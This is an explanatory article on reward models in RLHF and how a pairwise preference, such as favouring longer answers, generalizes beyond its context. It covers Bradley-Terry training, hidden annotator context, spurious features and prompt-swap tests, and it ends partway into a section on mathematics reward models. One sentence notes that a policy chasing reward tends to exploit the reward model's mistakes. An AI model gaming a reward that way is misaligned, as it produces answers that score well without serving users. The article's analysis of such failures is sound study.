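# How reward models generalize a pairwise preference beyond the context it was given in

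## What is a reward model, and what context does a preference depend on?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because for most requests nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. People can still say which of two answers is better. Developers collect many of these judgements, called pairwise preferences, and train the reward model to give preferred answers higher scores. The reward model then scores answers to prompts that nobody has judged. The whole procedure, including the later step of training the language model to produce high-scoring answers, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

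A person who prefers one answer to another prefers it for a particular request. A long answer may suit someone who wants to learn a skill but annoy someone who only wants to know the date of an event. When a person chooses the longer answer, the recorded choice does not show whether they preferred length for that request or would prefer it for any request, and a reward model can generalize either way.

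### From one comparison to a score

An annotator, a person whom a developer pays to compare answers, might see the prompt "Show me how to fix a flat bicycle tyre" with two answers. One has twelve steps, a list of tools and a warning about pinching the inner tube. The other covers the job in two sentences. The annotator imagines a beginner and picks the long answer. The next prompt is "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" One answer is "1989", and the other gives the same year after four paragraphs on the Cold War. This time the annotator picks the short answer. We will call these two cases the tutorial and the quick fact.

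Each choice becomes a training record containing the prompt x, the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. Raters are asked for a choice instead of a grade because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may be confident about which of two answers is better without knowing whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1. The rejected answer also affects what a reward model can learn from the record. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, Zhao notes, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. If the two answers are nearly alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

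To turn choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength p. Item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where r can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

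P(y₁ beats y₂ for prompt x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

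Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimizing the average of this loss over all records:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The reward model is trained by logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the model scores both answers the same, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to this difference equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so records that the model already gets right with confidence have little effect.

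Reward modeling can work without assuming that human values are a single number. Zhao treats the scalar reward as a stand-in for whatever criteria the annotators applied to the data they saw, and notes that the labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values.

A reward model of this kind takes in text and outputs a number. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call it discriminative in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models. They contrast it with a general language model that reads written evaluation criteria and then judges the answers, commonly called an LLM judge.

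### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, which in this role has the name policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Developers also charge a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this stage, since a policy that chases reward without restraint tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. With π(y|x) for the policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π₀ for the reference model and β for the price of drift, the aim is to maximize the average of

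r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Zhao proves that the best possible policy for this objective is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Real training only approximates this, but the formula gives a feel for the stakes. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model wrongly puts the long Berlin Wall answer 2 points ahead. The ideal policy's odds of giving the long answer over the short one then go up by a factor of e², about 7.4. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 55.

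Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on the preference records, without a separate reward model. To do this, it solves the formula above for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Why the score has no fixed zero

Take any reward function r and add to it some amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The new reward is r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

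r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The added amount c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two of those answers are compared. The probability of each comparison, the loss on each record, and the winner of best-of-N sampling therefore don't change. The ideal policy doesn't change either, because the factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x). So if the tyre answer scores 5 and the Berlin Wall answer scores 1, we can't tell from those scores which answer did its job better.

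This indifference comes from the convention of comparing answers only within one prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not require this convention, and that annotators could just as well compare answers to different prompts. The offset also matters when someone ranks answers to many prompts in one list, for instance to pick training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which left every within-prompt ranking unchanged. But when they kept the top 30% of a pool of answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the average rating of the kept answers dropped by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six open reward models in their main test. The offsets evidently held some useful information about quality,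 even though pairwise training does not determine them.

A reward model can give very different scores under different prompts and still apply exactly the same preference to all of them. The preference depends on the prompt only if the gap between the answers' scores changes from one prompt to another.

### The layers of context

The prompt is the most visible thing a preference can depend on. Zhou and colleagues note that people want a concise answer when they ask for a summary, but not necessarily when they ask for creative writing. Similarly, a request for help with a violent crime calls for a hard refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for care. They sorted their benchmark into 49 scenarios for this reason.

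However, prompts leave out a lot of context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use a simple model to describe this. A user has an intent and writes a prompt that expresses part of it. The annotator guesses the intent from the prompt and chooses the answer that best serves that guess. In their formula, the Bradley-Terry probability depends on the intent, and the prompt is only evidence of what the intent is. In their example, two students might make the same request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, but the one in a nutrition class would want it to cover vitamins and food history, while the one in a business competition would want it to cover sales.

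Even when the question asks for a quick fact about the Berlin Wall, each layer of context in the table below could make the longer answer better.

| Layer of context | What could favour the longer answer | Does a standard reward model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user adds "and explain why" | Yes |
| Earlier conversation | The user mentioned an essay on 1989 two messages ago | If the developer includes earlier messages |
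| System prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant) | "You are a history tutor" | If the developer includes it |
| User | A pupil who has never heard of the Cold War | Only if the text reveals it |
| Purpose | Exam revision, where a pub quiz would need only the year | Only if the text reveals it |
| Annotation guidelines | "Prefer complete answers" | No |
| Annotator's guess at the purpose | "This looks like homework" | No |

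The guidelines and the annotator's guess influence the choice, but the training record holds only a prompt and two answers. Hidden context is anything that influenced the annotator but is missing from the reward model's input. An LLM judge's instructions can at least include the guidelines.

Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65% between human annotators on two-way choices, where random choices would agree half the time, and they connect the low figure to unstated context. Unstated context probably explains part of the disagreement, but annotators also get tired, make mistakes and have different tastes, so the 35% disagreement rate is not a measure of missing context.

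### Basic and non-basic judgements

In 1970, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished "basic" from "non-basic" value judgements, a distinction that fits this problem well. A judgement is basic if the person making it means it to apply "under all conceivable circumstances", and non-basic otherwise. Someone who says that a tax is good may mean it as a principle, or may mean it only for the current economy and take it back if the economy changed.

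Pitis and colleagues apply this to annotation and think that many preference queries, perhaps most, call for a non-basic judgement. The better answer may depend on the user's education for a technical question, on whether the user is a doctor for a medical one, and on where the user lives for one about etiquette. In each case, one more fact about the situation could reverse the preference. If developers train on such judgements as they stand, the model may also learn the annotators' assumptions.

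A click on "answer A" looks the same whether or not the judgement behind it was basic. In Zhao's medical example, an annotator prefers a cautious answer that states its uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The label doesn't record whether the caution decided the choice, how much it mattered, or whether the annotator would still prefer the longer answer if both included the caveat. The label is consistent with many possibilities, and the reward model has to infer one from the pattern across other records.

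### Two kinds of rule

A reward model may learn a preference about length as a context-conditional rule, which applies only under certain conditions ("longer is better in tutorials"), or as a context-free rule, which applies to any prompt ("longer is better").

The same distinction shows up when the reward is split into parts:

r(x, y) = c(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)

The offset c(x) cancels in every comparison, as before. The prompt-free reward g(y) depends only on the answer and represents context-free rules. The term h(x, y) depends on both the prompt and the answer, and only it can make a preference reverse from one prompt to another.

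The split needs a convention, because moving any amount from g to h leaves the total unchanged. A natural choice is to make h average to zero for each answer over some collection of prompts. (Later work splits the reward with information theory instead.) With this choice, the split depends on which prompts are in the collection. If it contained only requests for tutorials, a preference for long answers would end up in g and look context-free, even if the model wouldn't reward length when the prompt asks for a quick fact.

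The tyre instructions don't answer the question about the Berlin Wall, so the preference carries over between the two cases through a shared feature, length. Suppose g gives a longer answer 1 extra point and h ignores length. The longer answer then has a 73% probability of winning in both cases. Now suppose g ignores length, while h adds 1 point for a longer answer in the tutorial and subtracts 1 in the quick fact. The longer answer's probability of winning is then 73% in the tutorial and 27% in the quick fact, which matches the annotator's preferences.

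A mixture is also possible. Let g give 1.5 points for length and let h add or subtract 1 as before. The gap is now 2.5 for the tutorial and 0.5 for the quick fact. The probability the model assigns to the longer answer being preferred therefore falls from 92% to 62%, but the four paragraphs on the Cold War still score higher than the short answer. A test that only checks whether the prompt affects the score, or even the gap, would miss this mistake.

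Context-free rules can still be useful. A wrong date or a garbled sentence is a defect in a tutorial, an essay or a one-line reply. A reward model that needed separate evidence for every type of request before it preferred true statements to false ones would be close to useless. Even these rules have exceptions (a teacher may ask for three wrong options for a multiple-choice test), and few preferences would meet Sen's standard if one took "all conceivable circumstances" literally. The problem is spurious transfer, which occurs when a reward model applies a preference in a context where the people who gave it would not hold it.

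## Why can training on comparisons produce a context-free rule?

Training can produce a context-free rule for three reasons. The data may contain no case where the rule fails, the reward model's input may not show whether the rule applies, or the context-free rule may be easier to learn. To illustrate all three, suppose 80% of prompts ask for a tutorial and 20% ask for a quick fact. Annotators pick the longer answer 90% of the time for tutorials and 10% of the time for quick facts. The two answers in each pair differ only in length.

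The reward model then only has to learn the length weight, which is how many more points a longer answer gets than a shorter one. With a length weight of w, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose the longer answer with probability σ(w), so their actual choices correspond to a weight of 2.20 in tutorials and −2.20 in quick facts. The table compares four rules by their average training loss in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

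| Rule | Length weight in tutorials | Length weight in quick facts | Loss on tutorials | Loss on quick facts | Loss on the 80/20 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Context-free, strong | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.677 |
| Context-free, moderate | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.406 | 1.242 | 0.573 |
| Length ignored | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

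Even the correct rule has a loss of 0.325, because annotators go against their usual choice 10% of the time.

### The data contain no quick facts

If the developer collects comparisons only for tutorials, the loss depends only on how the reward model scores tutorials. A model that adds 2.20 points for length everywhere reaches a loss of 0.325. A model that adds 2.20 points for length in tutorials reaches the same loss whether it penalizes length in quick facts or adds 50 points for it. Ten times as many tutorial comparisons would leave all of these rules tied.

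*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the distance between the model's choice probabilities and the true ones. The weight of each comparison is how often annotators compared those two answers under that prompt. Comparisons that never occur get a weight of zero, so the loss does not directly constrain what the model does with them.

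Missing combinations of prompt type and objective can cause problems even when the data includes every type of prompt. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one set of conversations in which annotators chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the more harmless one. The prompts in the two sets also differ, since annotators testing harmlessness tend to write provocative requests. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to a provocative request is more helpful. They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons and gave each model the objective behind each label as an input.

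When the training data paired each set of prompts with only its own objective, all three models did well on familiar combinations but scored just under 55% on the missing ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as more of the missing combinations were added to the training data. The objective was always in the input, so hidden context can't explain the failure. We can't tell from the low score exactly which wrong rule the models had learned, but they clearly hadn't learned how the objective and the type of prompt combine.

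Rare combinations cause a milder version of the same problem. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored answers by a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. They then tested on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With a correlation of 0.9, such pairs make up only about 14% of the data if the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated qualities and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would barely have shown the problem.

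### The reward model cannot see the difference

Now suppose the data contain both cases, but every prompt reads "Tell me about the fall of the Berlin Wall". Of the people who send it, 80% want a lesson and 20% want only the date. The annotators know who wants what, perhaps from a note on their screen, but this information isn't in the training record.

The model must use one length weight for everyone. The longer answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of all comparisons, and a weight of 1.05 predicts that rate, with a loss of 0.573 nats. No rule that relies on this prompt alone can do better, because the extra 0.248 nats over the correct rule comes from not knowing who is asking. The 74% is too low for learners and 64 percentage points too high for people who want the date. A developer who uses the model for best-of-N sampling will give everyone the long answer.

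Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study such hidden context in general, including the annotator's identity, the objective behind a label, and momentary errors of judgement. They prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer from the pool. With only two answers in the pool, the long answer's count is 0.74 and the short answer's is 0.26.

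*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the trained rewards rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against its rivals. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to one answer's reward doesn't change the loss, so the answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any reward to each answer.

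A Borda ranking can differ from a majority vote because it depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool for the Berlin Wall prompt contains a full history, "1989", and "in the late 1980s". Learners make up 80% of users and rank the answers in that order. The other users rank "1989" first, "in the late 1980s" second and the history last. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the history beats each of the other answers 80% of the time, so its Borda count, or average win rate, is 0.8. "1989" beats the history 20% of the time and "in the late 1980s" every time, so its count is 0.6.

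If someone adds three rewordings of the vague answer, the history stays at 0.8 but "1989" rises to 0.84 and ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to language models, which readily produce many versions of one answer. So hidden context won't always produce the rule most people would choose.

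Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters. Suppose the long answer is worth 1 point more than the short one to each learner and 10 points less to each person who wants the date. The short answer is better by 1.2 points on average, but the long answer wins 74% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant with the same problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their choices removes this information from the assistant's answers, although it matters a great deal to the minority.

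If hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking will usually still match the ranking by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover average benefit from comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data.

One experiment tested hidden context by training reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, or both. The combined data didn't show which objective each comparison was labeled for. The models then scored harmful and safe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model was also less accurate than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness (68.2% against 72.6%).

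One variant of the reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. In this variant, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both. Mixing the objectives therefore created conflicts that the model could not resolve from the text.

The prompts in HH-RLHF often reveal which objective an annotator was using, even when the objective isn't labeled. For example, a request for help with a crime probably came from the harmlessness set. A model that interprets prompts well enough could infer much of this missing information, so whether the context is absent or just hard to use depends partly on the model.

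### How one judgement changes the scores of other answers

When the data contain only tutorials, the loss doesn't constrain how much weight the reward model gives to length in answers to quick factual questions. The trained model will still give length a specific weight there, and the source of that weight depends on how the model represents text.

A standard reward model consists of a language model and a linear head. The language model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h(x, y). The head multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results to get the reward. This is the inner product r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where u is the list of weights.

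Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what one training step does if it updates only the head. After a step of size η on the record (x, y⁺, y⁻), the reward of any answer ȳ to any other prompt x̄ changes by

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · q · h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

where q is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. To see how an unseen preference changes, take two answers to x̄ and subtract the change for one from the change for the other:

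change in the unseen reward gap = η · q · (d̄ · d)

Here d is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' representations in the training pair, and d̄ is the same difference for the unseen pair. Training on a judgement about the first pair moves the model's preference on the unseen pair the same way if the two differences point in similar directions, and has no effect if they are at right angles. The formula has no term for whether the people who gave the judgement would want it to apply to the unseen pair.

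Suppose longer answers differ from shorter ones in the same entry of h, whatever the prompt. Training on a comparison where the long tutorial was preferred then raises that entry's weight, which gives long answers to quick factual questions the same advantage. An entry that only recorded whether the prompt asks for a tutorial would be equal for both answers and cancel, like the offset c(x). A reward model can therefore detect tutorial requests perfectly and still have no separate length rule for them.

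A conditional rule needs a number in which context and length interact. Let the first number in h increase by 1 for the longer answer under any prompt, and let the second increase by s in tutorials and decrease by s in quick facts. The differences between the longer and the shorter answer are

d(tutorial) = (1, s) and d(quick fact) = (1, −s)

The inner product of d(tutorial) with itself is 1 + s², and its inner product with d(quick fact) is 1 − s². Each tutorial judgement therefore changes the gap for quick facts by a fraction (1 − s²)/(1 + s²) of the change for tutorials. At s = 0 the preference carries over in full, at s = 0.3 the fraction is 83%, and at s = 1 nothing carries over.

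These fractions also determine the weight for quick facts when training uses tutorials alone. If the head starts at zero, every step adds a multiple of (1, s), and training settles when the tutorial weight reaches 2.20. The weight for quick facts is then 2.20 × (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). With s = 0.3, that is 1.83, so the model gives a long answer about the Berlin Wall an 86% chance of winning, even though nobody judged such a pair. With s = 1, the chance is 50%.

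Most developers also train the language model underneath the head, so h changes too. Razin and colleagues show that this adds terms to the formula that depend on the details of the network and are hard to interpret. In their experiments, they trained all the parameters, and the results still matched the predictions of the simpler analysis. The formula is probably a good guide to the direction of the effect, but we can't use it to work out how large s is in a real reward model.

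In one of those experiments, the prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. In training, four answers expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement. When the researchers paraphrased all eight answers, reward models with a linear head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, because the hidden representation of agreement is similar whichever words express it. This carry-over is useful because without it, a reward model would have to relearn every preference for every wording.

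By contrast, the reward that DPO trains implicitly was right only about 2% of the time on the paraphrases. This reward is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. Its updates depend on the particular tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer as well as on the hidden representations, so raising the reward of one answer can lower that of a paraphrase. But when Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit reward did as well as the linear head or better. How far a preference carries over thus depends on the form of the reward as well as on the data.

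### The context-free rule is easier to learn

Suppose the data now contain both kinds of prompt in the 80/20 mixture, and the hidden representation distinguishes them only weakly, with s = 0.3. A head with a weight of 0 on the first number and 7.3 on the second would be exactly right, since 7.3 × 0.3 is about 2.20. This conditional rule has a loss of 0.325, compared with 0.573 for the best context-free rule, so training with enough data and steps would eventually find it.

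However, the first training step moves quick facts in the wrong direction. A head of zeros gives every answer a 50% chance of winning. Averaged over the data, one step from there changes the longer answer's lead by η × (0.24 + 0.40s²) in tutorials and η × (0.24 − 0.40s²) in quick facts, where 0.24 is the longer answer's overall win rate of 74% minus 50%. With s = 0.3, the lead grows by 0.276η in tutorials and 0.204η in quick facts, so the model first learns that longer is better everywhere and learns the exception later. The first step would move quick facts in the right direction only if s were above 0.77.

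The model may never learn the exception if training stops early. The same can happen if the developer penalizes large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, because a weakly represented distinction needs a large weight. With a penalty of 0.025 times the sum of the squared weights, the fitted model at s = 1 gives the longer quick fact a 24% chance of winning, which is too high but still on the correct side of 50%. At s = 0.3, it gives 57%. The two cases differ only in how strongly the distinction is represented.

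Halpern and colleagues prove an extreme consequence of using one set of weights for all comparisons. Bradley-Terry training with a linear head on fixed representations can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less, which never happens when every answer can have its own reward. Fitting the many comparisons that point in one direction may reduce the training loss more than fitting a smaller group, even when every annotator agrees about the smaller group. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, but a mix of 20% quick facts and 80% tutorials is the kind of imbalance that makes them possible.

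### When surface features gain weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theory of how a feature such as length gains weight. It divides the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it in the training data. Its theorem is about DPO with a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features plus a constant for each prompt. For such a policy, the DPO loss amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features, so the same algebra applies to a reward model with a linear head.

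They simplify the loss by assuming that reward gaps are small, and then solve for the weights that training reaches with unlimited data. For one causal and one spurious feature, their solution reduces to

spurious weight = (2/β) · (μₛ − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

Here μ_c and μₛ are the average differences, chosen answer minus rejected answer, in the causal and the spurious feature. The correlation between the two features' differences is ρ, with each feature scaled so that its average squared difference is 1.

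In the formula, a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Mean bias occurs when chosen answers have more of the feature on average, so that μₛ is above zero. Correlation leakage occurs when the feature correlates with quality, so that training assigns it some of the weight that belongs to quality. Leakage can also make the feature's weight negative. If the feature correlates with quality but chosen answers have no more of it than rejected ones, the model learns to score answers lower for having it.

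In the running example, length is the only feature. The chosen answer is longer in 74% of pairs and shorter in 26%, so μₛ = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. With β = 1, the formula gives a weight of 0.96, close to the exact value of 1.05.

According to the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero whenever there is mean bias or correlation, but it is zero if μₛ = ρμ_c, meaning that chosen answers lead in the spurious feature by exactly as much as its correlation with quality predicts. Within the small-gap approximation, this happens when annotators respond only to quality and the model can observe quality perfectly. This is consistent with Pukdee and colleagues' result that, with unlimited data, a model that can express the true preferences will recover them for every comparison the data cover.

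A spurious weight therefore lasts only if the feature still helps predict the choice after the model has used everything it can detect about quality; correlation alone is not enough. The feature may help because annotators like it for its own sake, or because the model measures quality poorly and the feature supplies some of the missing information. The second case must be common, since judging whether an explanation is correct is much harder than counting its words.

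Moya and colleagues also prove a bound on the error after deployment, when the spurious feature may no longer correlate with quality. One part of the bound is estimation error from the limited sample, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The other part is error from the changed conditions, which remains because more data of the same kind only make the estimates of the same weights more precise. In the running example, another million comparisons from the 80/20 mixture would give a more precise estimate of the context-free weight, 1.05, but its loss on quick facts would still be 1.242.

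The same pattern appeared in small neural networks trained on artificial data. As the number of training pairs increased from 2,000 to 128,000, accuracy on test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed levelled off at around 25%, well below chance.

Their language model test used hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and the amenities a particular traveller needed determined which of two hotels was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and several other attributes had no effect on quality, but in the training data better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, with ordinary DPO on 5,000 of these comparisons. It chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs that followed the same pattern. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant attributes were no longer correlated with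 quality, and to 64% when better hotels had older buildings and smaller lobbies.

The model's 64% accuracy is still above chance, so it had learned something about what makes a hotel good, but it also relied heavily on irrelevant attributes. Because those attributes followed quality almost perfectly in training, the model saw hardly any counterexamples. Real preference data are rarely so one-sided, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how large the effect would be there. Moya and colleagues propose adding tie pairs to the training data, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) works out which ties help most.

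The theory assumes invariance, meaning that people's preferences stay the same if someone changes the spurious features and leaves the causal ones alone. The hotel data were designed so that this is true of lobby size. It is false for length, which affects preferences in one direction for tutorials and in the other for quick facts. Treating length as spurious would mean giving it a weight of zero, which raises the loss in the running example from 0.573 to 0.693. The model would do better on quick facts and worse on tutorials, which are four times as common.

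Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the value of a feature such as conciseness usually depends on the task. The invariance assumption could still hold if we replaced length with a feature such as "as long as this request calls for" and treated that feature as causal. Length by itself would then be spurious, and the correct model would give it no weight. But a reward model has to combine the prompt with the answer to compute the new feature, and a model that already did this well would have little trouble learning the conditional rule.

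## How much does a reward model's verdict depend on the prompt?

A reward model can learn a preference that depends on the prompt or one that applies regardless of it, and accuracy on ordinary test data may not show which it has learned. A more direct test is to keep two answers fixed and change the prompt. If the difference between their rewards stays the same, the prompt doesn't affect the model's preference between those answers.

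### Swapping the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, with pairs of answers from two of its training datasets. They computed the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer under the original prompt, then under random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps under the random prompts stayed centred near their original values. If such a model scores the twelve-step tyre instructions above the two-sentence version, the gap will typically be about as large when the prompt asks about the Berlin Wall.

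Mao and colleagues blame the training data, which rarely contain the same pair of answers under two different prompts. A reward model can therefore reach a low loss even if its scores don't depend on the prompt.

However, QRM-Llama3-8B was trained on these pairs, so it may have partly memorized which answer wins in each. Its preferences between new answers could depend more on the prompt.

### Splitting a reward gap in two

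To measure how much of a gap depends on the prompt, Mao and colleagues write the gap under prompt x as a sum:

gap(x) = a + b(x)

Here *a* is the prompt-free part and *b(x)* is the prompt-related part. Like the earlier split into *g* and *h*, this one needs a condition that determines how much goes into each part.

Mao and colleagues take this condition from information theory. Imagine drawing a winner for each pair twice, once with probability σ(b(x)) and once with the reward model's own probability averaged over prompts. The first winner must carry no information about the second, so that b contains nothing prompt-free. (A similar requirement keeps information about the prompt out of a, and it holds automatically because a depends only on the answers.) A useless split also passes: if b is infinite and a is minus infinity, the first winner never varies and so carries no information about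 anything. To exclude such splits, Mao and colleagues choose the one that makes the first winner as unpredictable as possible. They prove that a split is optimal in this sense if every pair of answers satisfies

average over prompts of σ(b(x)) = 1/2

In other words, the prompt-related part favours neither answer on average. Since b(x) = gap(x) − a, we need the value of a that brings the average to 1/2. Raising a always lowers the average, so a binary search will find that value.

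For example, suppose that 80% of prompts for the long and short answers about the fall of the Berlin Wall ask for a lesson and 20% ask for the year. A reward model with the correct rule scores the long answer 2.20 points higher than the short one when the prompt asks for a lesson, and 2.20 points lower when it asks for the year. If all rewards lie between −5 and 5, a must lie between −10 and 10. Each step of the search for a tests the midpoint of the remaining range.

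| Range for a | Trial value | Average of σ(gap − trial value) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0 | 0.74 | a is higher |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 0.05 | a is lower |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 0.34 | a is lower |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.58 | a is higher |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | 1.875 | 0.47 | a is lower |

The search closes in on a = 1.71. The prompt-related part is then 0.49 for a lesson and −3.91 for the year.

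This model has exactly the right rule, so a large prompt-free gap can simply reflect which prompts are most common.

Mao and colleagues show that averaging each answer's reward over prompts, though simpler, can favour an answer that loses under almost every prompt. In their example, the first answer scores 1,000,000 under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while the second scores 0 under that prompt and 1 under the rest. The first answer's average is 1,000 and the second's is 0.999, although the second wins under 99.9% of prompts. The binary search gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 in favour of the second answer, because even an enormous gap under one prompt can't push a probability above 1.

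### Where the split can mislead

Mao and colleagues say their main limitation is treating the reward as the sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, which may not suit every reward model and dataset. Where it doesn't, the two parts they estimate may differ from the true ones. So they don't use the prompt-related part as a separate score, and only use the prompt-free part to decide which pairs to train on next.

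They also simulated a reward that multiplies the two parts instead of adding them, using the answer's length and a quality score that depended on the prompt. The additive split could not recover the true factors, but most pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer still got a smaller prompt-free gap than the others, as they should when the reward favours length. So the split may sort pairs roughly correctly even when its exact values are wrong.

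Another problem is that the search handles each pair separately, so the gaps it finds may be inconsistent. With the same 80/20 mixture of prompts, suppose that answers A, B and C tie under the common prompt, while under the rare one A beats B by 10 points and B beats C by 10. The prompt-free gap is then 0.51 for all three pairs. No set of prompt-free rewards could produce those gaps, because the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the other two.

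The result also depends on the weight given to each prompt. In theory, this weight is the probability that the two answers came from that prompt. Developers can compute it if they have the language model that wrote the answers. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. At p = 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, however strongly the reward model responds to the prompt. At lower values, unrelated prompts affect the split, so prompts about tyres count when the two answers are about the Berlin Wall, even though their exact weights would be close to zero.

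The method covers only reward models that score one answer at a time. Mao and colleagues exclude LLM judges that compare two answers, because the judge's preference can change with the order of the answers. They also exclude DPO's implicit reward, because it can be very unstable when an answer is paired with an unrelated prompt.

### Deleting the question from a mathematics problem

In another test, reported in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the prompt from the input to four mathematics reward models, two from the Skywork family and two based on Llama 3.1. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and they learn from solutions labeled right or wrong instead of pairwise preferences.

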